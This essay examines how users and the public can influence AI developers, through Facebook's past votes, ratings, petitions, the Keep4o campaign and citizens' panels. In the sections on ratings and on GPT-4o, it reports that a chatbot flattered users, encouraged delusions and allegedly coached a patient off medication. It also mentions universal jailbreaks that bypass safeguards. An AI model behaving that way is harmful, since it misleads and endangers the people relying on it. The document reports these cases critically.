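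Some researchers thought the votes were mainly for show. Kobie, in *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, quotes them describing the first vote as "democracy theatre", which used the appearance of user involvement to ward off criticism. Facebook's advertising and its use of outside auditors suggest that it took the first vote more seriously than that. But by 2012 it must have known that no vote would bind it.

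Facebook gave a different reason for ending the votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, its head of communications, Schrage (2012), wrote that the 7,000-comment trigger had encouraged quantity over quality. Some evidence supports this. Ortutay (2012), in *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues*, reported that users tended to leave objections of one or two words. Engelmann and colleagues found many copied messages, including declarations that users wrongly believed would stop Facebook from using their data. The trigger had also become easier to reach, falling from a comment by about one user in 29,000 in 2009 to one in 150,000 by the end of 2012.

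Facebook could have raised the threshold for triggering a vote or asked for a different kind of support. Instead, it abolished the vote and kept the comments, which it had just described as poor. It also offered webcasts and a way to put questions to its chief privacy officer. Before the June vote, Schrage had also argued in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that regulators in the United States and Ireland now held the company to account. Regulators can enforce privacy law, but they don't tell a company what its users want.

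The comments may have achieved more than the votes did. Schrage wrote that Facebook had processed more than 150,000 of them since 2009 and made "dozens of substantive changes" in response. One fairly modest change came in December 2012, after users asked about data sharing between Facebook and its affiliates. The company added that it would follow the law and get consent where the law required it, as Schrage (2012) explained in *Responding to Your Feedback*, but it still went ahead with the sharing.

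Protests outside the official procedure did even better. In 2007 Facebook backed away from Beacon, a controversial marketing technique, after 50,000 users signed a petition. Nearly 12 times as many people voted against the changes in December 2012 but failed to stop them. The issues were different, so the comparison is rough, but the quorum probably made it easier for Facebook to refuse. A petition with 589,141 signatures would have looked enormous, but the same number of votes looked like a turnout of less than a tenth of one percent.

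### Ratings and reports in AI products

Users of AI products can usually rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they have nothing like a ballot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for these ratings. Staff look at the totals in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version of a model so the company can compare it with the current one. OpenAI can also use ratings as a reward signal in training, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers users liked. A rating can therefore influence a model even if nobody at the company reads it.

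Of all forms of user feedback, ratings have had the largest documented effect on a model, and the effect was harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes several training changes combined to cause this, and that the ratings probably made it worse.

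Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The team responsible for its tone had warned that it was too sycophantic, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation. But users in the A/B test liked the model and came back more often. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on April 25, then began withdrawing the update three days later.

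OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good. It had also promised, in an earlier post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Anthropic's researchers found that sycophancy is common among AI assistants, and that human preferences for flattering answers probably help to cause it (Fortune, 2026). Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a later study in *Science*, which found that chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view. Participants preferred the flattering models even when these gave them bad advice, and became less likely to apologise to others. Users may well, therefore, give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that is misleading them.

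Written reports can be more useful because they describe what happened. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a surge of puzzling emails in March 2025, a month before the faulty update. The emails came from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Many of them sounded like praise, but read carefully, they were among the first signs that the chatbot was encouraging delusions.

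User feedback also helped OpenAI catch its mistake in April, because staff monitored it, among other signals, over the weekend after the release. The same kind of feedback had contributed to the problem a few weeks earlier. It became useful for safety once staff looked for signs of harm rather than counting how many people were pleased.

Report buttons could make such signs easier to collect. OpenAI lists user feedback among its ways of detecting a safety incident, but it doesn't seem to publish how many reports its staff read or how many lead to a change. A user who reports a dangerous answer therefore has less information than Facebook users had in 2012, when they could at least see the vote count.

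### Comments, bounties and interviews

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how models should behave, gives users something more specific to object to. OpenAI invited public comments on the first version in 2024. The staff who write the rules can use these comments, but the company doesn't have to change a rule or explain why it won't, however many comments it receives. The clearest changes that OpenAI has attributed to public opinion came from a survey of people it recruited, rather than from open comments.

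Published rules are still useful to people whose comments lead to no changes. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so critics could judge the GPT-4o update by OpenAI's own standard.

Companies give closer attention to reports submitted for bounties, which are payments for finding flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions. The companies' security staff check the submissions, and a confirmed jailbreak gives them something specific to fix. However, the company picks the target and often vets participants. A researcher can use a bounty to show that a safeguard fails, but not to argue that the company should test for a different risk or delay the model.

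Interviews let users explain themselves at more length. In late 2025 Anthropic published a study in which its model Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. Anthropic's researchers analysed the answers, but no safety decision is publicly known to have resulted. Such interviews could uncover problems that nobody at the company had thought to ask about, if the interviewer lets people wander off the subject.

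### How users brought back GPT-4o

ChatGPT users won a quick victory in August 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Many users complained on Reddit and X. In a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

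Within days, Altman restored the model for paying subscribers and admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. He also promised to show users which model was answering them and to give "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed GPT-4o again, according to VentureBeat.

Users protested for several reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it, mostly for work. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts and were all in English, so they are weak evidence of what most ChatGPT users wanted.

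OpenAI had good reason to give in to users and restore GPT-4o, because it could do so quickly and unhappy subscribers could stop paying. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the reversal to subscribers who cancelled.

The campaign, known as Keep4o, has been much less successful since then. In September 2025, ChatGPT began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users objected, but OpenAI defended the switching as a safety measure and continued it. On January 29, 2026, the company gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

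OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. According to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, campaigners replied that the figure was misleading because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all.

The second protest was larger than the first. Wu collected 61,846 posts under the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, and activity peaked around February, when OpenAI retired the model despite the protest. By October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and some campaigners were asking only that OpenAI not delete the model. ITHome reported that the company had not replied.

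Although users lost the original model, OpenAI says their complaints shaped two later ones, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and tone. Users may soon have another chance to influence the company, because it plans to retire GPT-5.6 on December 23, 2026, and some subscribers are already threatening to cancel. OpenAI now generally retires models that are two generations old, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*.

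### Whether users want what is safe

Users' wishes about GPT-4o often conflicted with safety. OpenAI had withdrawn the worst version months before the August protest, so users were not asking for that one back. But the company still considered GPT-5 safer because it led to less unhealthy emotional reliance. Wu recounts that an OpenAI employee wrote on X in November 2025 that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Safety staff and GPT-4o's most devoted users might well have voted in opposite ways.

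The protest also led OpenAI to change the newer model, GPT-5, which users had complained was too cold. OpenAI made it more sycophantic, according to Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*, though the company described such changes as making the model warmer. This came only a few months after OpenAI had promised to be more careful about what users liked.

A lawsuit filed in October 2026 illustrates how serious the harm from restoring a model at users' request might be. The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o encouraged her to come off her medication without medical supervision and to hide this from her doctors. She died in February 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death*, the conversations took place that January and February. GPT-4o was available then only because users had persuaded OpenAI to bring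 it back.

The allegations are unproven, and nobody can know whether another model would have answered her differently. OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her family's lawyers also criticise the Model Spec for making refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule while giving less authority to its guidance on medical advice. A member of the public could have raised the same objection in a comment on the rules, but OpenAI wouldn't have had to answer it.

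Wu's figures suggest that users protested for a mix of reasons, so it would be too simple to conclude that OpenAI should have ignored the protest. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% appealed to users' rights and 28% said that no other model was an adequate replacement. These percentages are approximate because Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, interprets the campaign differently, as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about what the models could do.

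OpenAI could also have met some of the campaign's demands with little loss of safety. It can tell people which model is answering them and warn them well before it removes one, whatever it thinks of the model. Platformer argued that users should have at least several months to adjust unless a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. A gradual withdrawal might even be safer for people who have come to rely on a chatbot for emotional support.

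Users are much less able to judge the largest risks. They can notice if a chatbot lies to them, but they can't tell from their own conversations whether it would help a stranger make a virus. They may also want abilities that would be dangerous if other people had them. One subscriber who objected to the retirement of GPT-5.6 called it the only model "usable for cybersecurity research". That person may well be defending computers from attack, but a model that refuses fewer requests about hacking could also help an attacker.

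The people who speak up are also unusual. The 61,846 posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, while ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. People who had found GPT-4o's flattery harmful, or who had moved on to a newer model, had little reason to post under a hashtag used to ask OpenAI to keep GPT-4o.

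## Panels drawn from the public

A panel drawn by lot is a group of people chosen at random to mirror a population, who learn about a question, discuss it and give advice. Through such a panel, a developer can hear from people who would never join a protest or post under a hashtag. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all consulted samples of the public, though not always with a discussion, and they mostly asked how a model should treat its users. No leading developer seems to have asked a panel whether to release a model or which catastrophic risks to test for.

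### How a panel works

Organisers begin with a question and a population, such as all adults in the United States. They invite many people at random, usually by post, by phone or through a survey company. Most people ignore the invitation. From those who accept, the organisers pick a group that matches the population in age, sex, region, education and other traits. Paying members makes it easier for people with little spare time to take part.

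The members read a briefing on the main arguments on each side. They talk in small groups and agree on questions to put to experts who disagree with one another. In Deliberative Polling, a method associated with the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, everyone also answers the same questionnaire before and after, so the organisers can see how opinions change once people know more. The organisers may also poll a control group of similar people who didn't take part, to check that the change didn't come from something in the news.

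A citizens' assembly uses the same kind of lottery as a deliberative poll, but its members spend several days writing recommendations together. A poll gives a developer percentages for options that the organisers wrote, while an assembly can suggest options that the organisers had not considered.

Balancing a panel doesn't remove every bias. People who accept an invitation to discuss AI are probably more interested in it than people who refuse, even if the two groups match in age. But a few hundred people invited at random can still represent a population better than the hundreds of thousands who chose to vote on Facebook's terms of service.

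### What AI companies have asked

Meta has used panels most often. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* lists a Meta Community Forum for every year from 2022 to 2025. The 2023 forum asked what principles should guide chatbots when they give advice and interact with people, according to Democracy Technologies. The 2024 forum asked how AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, should offer "proactive, personalized experiences", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, reports that the two forums together involved 1,500 people from six countries, who were open to many uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed.

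In November 2025 Meta held a forum on AI agents with Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. It brought together 503 people from the United States and India on a video platform that uses AI to help run discussions. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing for balance, and some answered participants' questions. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy to let agents do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising anything. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents to ask about a user's culture rather than guess it from location or language.

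Neither Stanford's account nor Meta's mentions a product that any of the six companies changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings "underscore the importance" of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities. Companies can easily welcome advice like that, so a recommendation that was expensive to follow would better test a panel's influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among the six, although Stanford said more companies would join a second forum in 2026.

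In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a set of principles for training Anthropic's model Claude. Participants proposed principles online and voted on one another's, without the briefing and discussion that a deliberative panel would have had. Researchers removed duplicates, reworded the results slightly and used them to train an experimental model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. This is one of the few exercises where outsiders can trace a suggestion from the public into a product, though one clause is a small result for 1,000 people's work.

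In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI didn't promise to adopt any of their findings. It then set up a team to continue the work, and in 2025 that research led to changes in the Model Spec.

For the 2025 project, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses using the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

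The 80% agreement is weaker support for OpenAI's rules than it sounds, because participants never read the rules and the model that applied them had already been trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

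Staff had some reason not to adopt everything. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so nothing prompted them to consider the effects of millions of people using the same feature. A person might reasonably want help writing a persuasive political message and still object to a model that could produce targeted propaganda on a huge scale. A panel with a briefing and time for discussion could have weighed both. OpenAI acknowledged that it would need more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes.

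CIP also runs Global Dialogues, repeated online surveys and discussions about AI with people in many countries. CIP is a nonprofit, so no single developer controls the agenda. People can also compare answers across rounds. One round asked how far people would trust agents to act for them, and CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says that round was developed in close partnership with the six-company forum. But no developer has publicly promised to respond to the dialogues' findings.

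Most of these exercises dealt with a model's manners or values. The questions about agents came closer to safety, since an agent that needs approval before it moves money can do less damage. None of the exercises covered the decisions in a safety framework. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as separate from the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Model Spec contains some firm safety rules, such as a ban on helping with bombs, but these have higher authority, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that it would be less likely to adopt the public's changes to such rules.

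### Five advisers chosen by OpenAI

OpenAI took a different approach to getting advice about its nonprofit. In April 2025 it appointed the labour leader Dolores Huerta, Monica Lozano, Robert Ross and Jack Oliver as advisers to a commission convened by Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors. OpenAI (2025) asked them to report within 90 days on how its philanthropy could address long-term social problems.

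A lottery would have been very unlikely to pick anyone like Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union. Well-known advisers can attract publicity and get meetings that an ordinary panel member could not. But OpenAI chose all five commissioners, so outsiders had to trust both the company's choice and the commissioners' independence. According to Newsday, the commissioners tried to protect that independence by avoiding all contact with Sam Altman, though they spoke to senior researchers.

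The commission consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months, through listening sessions in California and requests for written comments. The organisations represented more than 7 million Americans, according to the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025), but that doesn't mean all of them gave an opinion. Some communities were sceptical of the process. People also complained that companies often consult the public after making the decision.

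In its July report, the commission went beyond philanthropy. It argued that AI was too consequential for any single sector to govern, and called for a nonprofit board whose highest loyalty was to the public mission, continued oversight by state attorneys general, and protection from interference by the for-profit company. Newsday summarized this as advice that the nonprofit should keep control. The commission also wanted the nonprofit to document how public input changed its behaviour, or why it didn't. The recommendations were not binding, and OpenAI's board thanked the commission in its reply without accepting any particular one.

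The nonprofit did keep control when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. But OpenAI had announced this in May, two months before the commission's report, so the commission probably didn't cause the decision. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) credited several other changes to nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who, unlike the commission, had legal authority over the nonprofit.

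The commission's influence is easiest to see in philanthropy, the subject on which OpenAI had asked for advice. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, mentioned the commission only in that connection. The nonprofit's initial $25 billion commitment, for health and for protecting society against AI's risks, was meant to build on the commission's recommendations. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 the nonprofit had hired several people to make grants but still had no chief executive.

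### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues devised a scale called the Democracy Levels to measure how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how much control has passed from the driver to the car.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | OpenAI's decisions to release models |
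| L1 | Gives advice when the company asks, on a question the company sets | Meta's forums, Anthropic's public constitution |
| L2 | Writes a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | None known at an AI developer |
| L3 | Writes a rule that the company must follow if it is feasible | None known at an AI developer |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts |
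| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes in future | None known at an AI developer |

OpenAI's 2025 survey and the six-company forum also fit L1, because the companies could interpret the results as they wished. The nonprofit commission had about the same power but was not designed to be representative.

The levels measure only power, so Ovadya and colleagues added 13 tests of quality. These include whether members represent the population and know enough, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can check it. A company that gives a badly run panel more power may bind itself to a bad decision. A high level also doesn't guarantee that the public is involved. The Oversight Board reaches L4 on individual posts, but its members are not a representative sample.

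L2 is the highest level at which a company can still refuse. The advice takes effect unless the company stops it through a procedure it has already announced, whereas at L1 the advice has no effect unless the company acts on it. Anthropic's exercise could have reached L2 if the company had decided beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would reject them. A developer can use different levels for different decisions, so it doesn't have to adopt L2 for all of them at once.

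Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest moral case for sharing power where a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. One of their examples is the safety threshold that a model must meet before release. The case is weaker for a chatbot's tone, because a user who dislikes it can often change the settings or switch to a rival. Developers have tended to consult the public on questions where the case is weaker.

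The scale has a gap for anyone designing a regular non-binding channel, because it gives companies no credit for holding panels automatically until the panels' decisions are binding. A company that consults the public once, on a question it chooses, gets the same L1 as one that must hold a panel every year and let its members choose the subject.

### The citizens' council in German-speaking Belgium

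The German-speaking Community of Belgium, also called Ostbelgien, has run a permanent system for non-binding advice from the public since 2019. The region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, but its parliament can make laws on subjects such as health and education. The parliament voted to create a citizens' council, which chooses topics and follows up on advice, and a series of temporary assemblies, which write the advice.

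According to Carnegie UK (2026), an official draws the council's 24 members by lot from people who have served on an assembly. A third of them are replaced after each assembly. The council decides how large each new assembly will be and when it must report. The official then invites people over 16 who hold no public office, and they may decline. The *Eupen Model* (2019), the proposal for the system, suggested assemblies of 25 to 50 people and one full-time employee to run the lottery, prepare information and find experts.

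Each assembly can reword its question and choose which experts to hear. Its members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public, and the committee must explain any it rejects. The council then receives regular progress reports. Within a year of discussing its response with the assembly, the committee invites the assembly's members back to another public meeting on what the government has done, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*.

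Parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form. Seven of the first assembly's 14 recommendations on care had some effect. The government set up scholarships for student nurses, and care homes gained councils for residents' relatives. In 2022, an assembly on schools proposed a partial ban on smartphones. A later group asked for a total ban, and the ban took effect in 2025.

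Some of these changes might have happened anyway. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) found that early recommendations often asked for things that already existed to some degree, or were too vague to turn into law. Repeated use has made the follow-up stronger. Members now explain the reasons behind each recommendation, so politicians can act on the aim even if they can't use the exact wording. Council members also meet ministers informally and sit in on committee meetings, which the original law didn't require.

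Parliament later dropped a rule that topics suggested by the public needed 100 signatures, because few reached that number. It had also planned for up to three assemblies a year, but this was too much work for the staff and the council. The law now provides for five in each parliamentary term, or about one a year.

Parliament has also taken back some control of the agenda. Under the original system, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, politicians had no control over the topics. Parliament's leadership can now propose at least one topic that the council must take up. Velghe and colleagues think this could help, because politicians are more likely to use advice on a subject they are about to legislate on, but they warn that parliament's influence over the agenda needs watching.

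### What a developer could copy

An AI developer could set up a similar council of people who had served on its earlier panels and so already knew how the company answers awkward questions. The council could choose one topic a year from suggestions by employees, users and the public, and the company could propose another. This would answer an objection to every developer exercise described above, that the company only asks the questions it likes. OpenAI even selected the individual prompts its participants saw.

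A yearly panel would suit slower decisions, such as which risks a safety framework covers, how much evidence a company needs before a release, or how it should treat people who depend on a model it wants to retire. The panel could finish its work before the company next revises its framework.

The Belgian council also has protections that a company would have to replace. A law requires the assemblies to take place, and the politicians who answer them need local people's votes. Facebook ended its user votes when they became inconvenient, and a developer could do the same with a council. The developer could make this harder by paying an outside organisation several years in advance and publicly promising not to change the rules during that time.

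Another objection is that members of the public don't know enough about AI. They couldn't check the code of a safeguard or estimate how much a model would help someone make a virus. But a decision about release also involves judging how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, and engineers have no special authority on that. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests that the public should set values and priorities while experts work out how to apply them. Rose, who helped build Meta's forums, admits that companies and governments treated many early projects as "nice to have" and kept them away from their main decisions.

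The line between values and facts is harder to draw when experts disagree. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million and another at one in a hundred, a panel can't just say how much risk it would accept and leave the estimate to them. It would have to decide whom to believe, or recommend a rule for handling the disagreement, such as waiting for more tests. The choice of experts could then determine the panel's conclusion, so the panel should be able to call experts of its own choosing, as Belgian assemblies can.

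Ordinary people can handle practical questions about AI when they have enough time. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Questions about frontier models would need more preparation. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a national council of 100 randomly selected people who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a list rather than write their own, and a government body would test how models trained on each behaved.

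Choosing from tested options is a good way to reduce the technical burden. But fewer people could accept the invitation if it required a three-month briefing. Those with demanding jobs or small children would be especially likely to refuse, so the briefing would make the council better informed but less representative. A developer could reduce this conflict by offering generous pay and spreading the sessions out, but couldn't remove it completely.

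Secrecy is harder to deal with. A panel judging a particular model might need unpublished test results, and a developer can't share details of a biological weapon risk or a security flaw with a group of strangers. Members could sign confidentiality agreements, much as German works councillors must keep trade secrets. But then they couldn't explain all their reasons to the public, and a company might label embarrassing results as secret.

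An outside evaluator could see the secret material and tell the panel whether the company's summary was accurate. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, doubt that this is enough, because the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply. They want a citizens' assembly independent of both the developers and national governments. A developer's own panel would be less independent, but it could still advise on the thresholds. Its members could discuss what chance of a deadly outbreak would be too high without seeing how a model might help cause one.

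## How many people must take part

A panel drawn by lot can work with a few dozen people because its organisers select the members. Petitions and votes are open to anyone who qualifies, so a developer that offers one has to decide how much support is enough. Four rules determine this: who may take part (eligibility), how much support gets a concern considered (the agenda threshold), how many people must vote before the result counts (the turnout quorum, if there is one) and what share of the votes a proposal needs to pass (the majority requirement).

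Union elections in the United States have a high threshold for calling a vote but no quorum. If 1,000 employees could join a union, at least 300 (30%) must show support before the National Labor Relations Board will hold a vote, according to the Board's *Conduct Elections*. The union wins with a majority of the votes cast. If only 400 employees vote, 201 votes are enough, fewer than the 300 needed to call the election.

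Rail and airline employees come under a different law, and the federal board that runs their elections originally required a union to win votes from a majority of all eligible employees (Federal Register, 2010). At the same company, a union with 400 votes for it and none against would have lost, because it needed 501. Not voting therefore had the same effect as voting against the union. In 2010, the board switched to requiring a majority of votes cast.

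When a threshold is set as a percentage, the number of people it requires depends on how many are eligible. If a developer with 5,000 employees also lets 3,000 contractors take part, a 5% agenda threshold rises from 250 signatures to 400. Including contractors may be fair, but it makes the threshold harder to reach if few of them follow the company's safety debates.

### What petition systems require

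British citizens and UK residents can petition the UK government and Parliament on an official website. A petition needs five supporters before staff check and publish it. The government replies at 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers the petition for debate at 100,000. MPs almost always debate petitions that reach 100,000, according to UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*.

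Even requiring five supporters makes a difference. From 2011 to 2015 the site published 39,899 petitions that got fewer than five signatures. Over the next four years, under the current system, it published 37 such petitions, according to *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019*.

The Obama administration had more trouble choosing a number. In September 2011 it opened a site called We the People and promised an official response to any petition with 5,000 signatures. Thirty petitions reached that threshold in the first week. Officials raised it to 25,000 and admitted that their estimates of participation had been "a wee bit on the low side", according to Nextgov's *White House Hikes Requirements for Responding to Petitions* (2011). In the week after Obama's re-election in November 2012, people posted 74 petitions about states leaving the Union, and several passed the new threshold.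 The White House answered them on January 11, 2013. Four days later it raised the threshold again, to 100,000 signatures within a month. Nextgov's *First White House Petition Crosses Raised Response Threshold* (2013) reports that officials said they had struggled to give full and timely replies, which took 54 days on average.

The European Citizens' Initiative lets EU citizens ask the European Commission to propose a law. An initiative needs at least seven organisers living in seven different member states. The Commission checks that the request is within its powers before registering it. The organisers then have a year to collect a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. If they succeed, the Commission must respond within six months, according to The Brussels Times' *European Citizens’ Initiative turns 15, drives EU law with 20 million voices*.

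| System | Signatures needed | Share of petitions that got them |
|---|---|---|
| Downing Street site, 2009–2011 | 500 for a reply | 6% |
| White House, first 12 days | 5,000 for a reply | 44% |
| White House, 2011–2013 | 25,000 for a reply | 9% |
| White House, 2013–2016 | 100,000 for a reply | 2% |
| UK Parliament, 2015–2017 | 10,000 for a reply | 4.4% |
| UK Parliament, 2015–2017 | 100,000 for a possible debate | 0.6% |
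| European Citizens' Initiative | 1 million for a reply | Nearly 12% |

The White House figures come from Pew Research Center's *‘We the People’*, which attributes most of the decline to the higher thresholds. Publicity around the launch probably also helped the first petitions. These percentages look better than the British ones partly because Pew counted only petitions with at least 150 signatures.

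In Euronews (2025), the campaigner Alberto Alemanno counted 14 successes among 121 registered European initiatives, a surprisingly high rate for a system that requires a million signatures. But people who have found organisers in seven countries and passed a legal check are already more serious than most people who start an online petition. Half of the 14 successful campaigns also reported more than €280,000 in funding, though one reported none, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026). A very high threshold may therefore measure how well organised a campaign is as much as how many people are worried.

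A developer could avoid the White House's mistake by first deciding how many concerns it can answer properly. It might promise to answer the 20 most popular each quarter, however many signatures they have. The workload would then stay the same even as the company grew, and the developer wouldn't need to change the rule in a busy week. But a serious concern could go unanswered because a campaign about something else was more popular that quarter. For comparison, the British government had answered 282 of the petitions listed on its site in April 2026 and had 20 still to answer, according to UK Government and Parliament's *Petitions*.

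### Most petitions get almost no signatures

Support for petitions is uneven. Vidgen and Yasseri (2019), in *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government*, studied 10,950 British petitions from 2015 to 2017. Of these, 64% got fewer than 100 signatures, while the top ten got 30% of all signatures. One petition, calling for a second referendum on leaving the EU, got 4.15 million.

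Successful petitions also tend to succeed quickly. On the older Downing Street site, 534 petitions reached the 500 signatures needed for a reply. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, found that 230 of them reached that number on the day they opened, and half within two days. Only 31 took more than a month. *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2013) also found that the first day was important on the replacement site, where petitions needed 10,000 signatures for a reply.

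A developer could therefore give petitions a 30-day window without losing many that would have succeeded. But fast growth depends on who hears about a petition at the start, and a researcher with few followers may need weeks to explain a technical flaw. That is a reason to let someone put a concern on the agenda before it reaches the threshold. The British committee can do this, and has arranged debates on a car insurance petition with 60,448 signatures and on visas for visiting relatives after three petitions collected a total of about 92,000.

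Once a petition passes the threshold, the number of signatures is also a poor measure of its support. Signing slowed after 500 signatures on the Downing Street site, and after both 10,000 and 100,000 on its successor. Organisers probably campaign less once they have what they wanted, and supporters may see no point in adding their names. A concern that stopped at 10,400 signatures might have reached 50,000 if the company had required that many.

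Duplicate petitions are another problem because they split support. The British site rejected 56% of the petitions in its published records from 2011 to 2019, about half of those because they duplicated an open petition. Two days after the 2016 referendum, 92% of the day's petitions were duplicates. A developer would probably also receive many duplicates after an alarming incident, and would do better to merge similar concerns and count each supporter once.

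### 5,000 employees and a billion users

For a developer with 5,000 employees and a billion users, a 30% turnout quorum, the level Facebook used, would require 1,500 voters in a staff vote or 300 million in a user vote. A determined campaign might reach that many employees, but 300 million people is nearly the population of the United States. Turnout of 0.067%, roughly what Facebook got in its last vote, would mean 670,000 users or about three employees.

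Most petition systems set their thresholds as fixed numbers rather than percentages. The table below shows each threshold as a share of the population the system serves, then applies the same share to the imaginary developer.

| Existing threshold | Approximate share of the population | Same share of 5,000 staff | Same share of a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reply (10,000) | 0.015% | 1 | 150,000 |
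| White House reply (100,000) | 0.03% | 2 | 300,000 |
| UK debate (100,000) | 0.15% | 7 | 1.5 million |
| European Citizens' Initiative (1 million) | 0.2% | 11 | 2.2 million |
| US union election | 30% | 1,500 | 300 million |

Countries require signatures from only a tiny share of the population because most people never see any particular petition, and the same is true of an app's users. A petition with 100,000 signatures would be a major campaign by most standards, yet represent only 0.01% of the developer's users. A fixed number of signatures therefore works better for users than a percentage, although the company should review it as the number of users changes.

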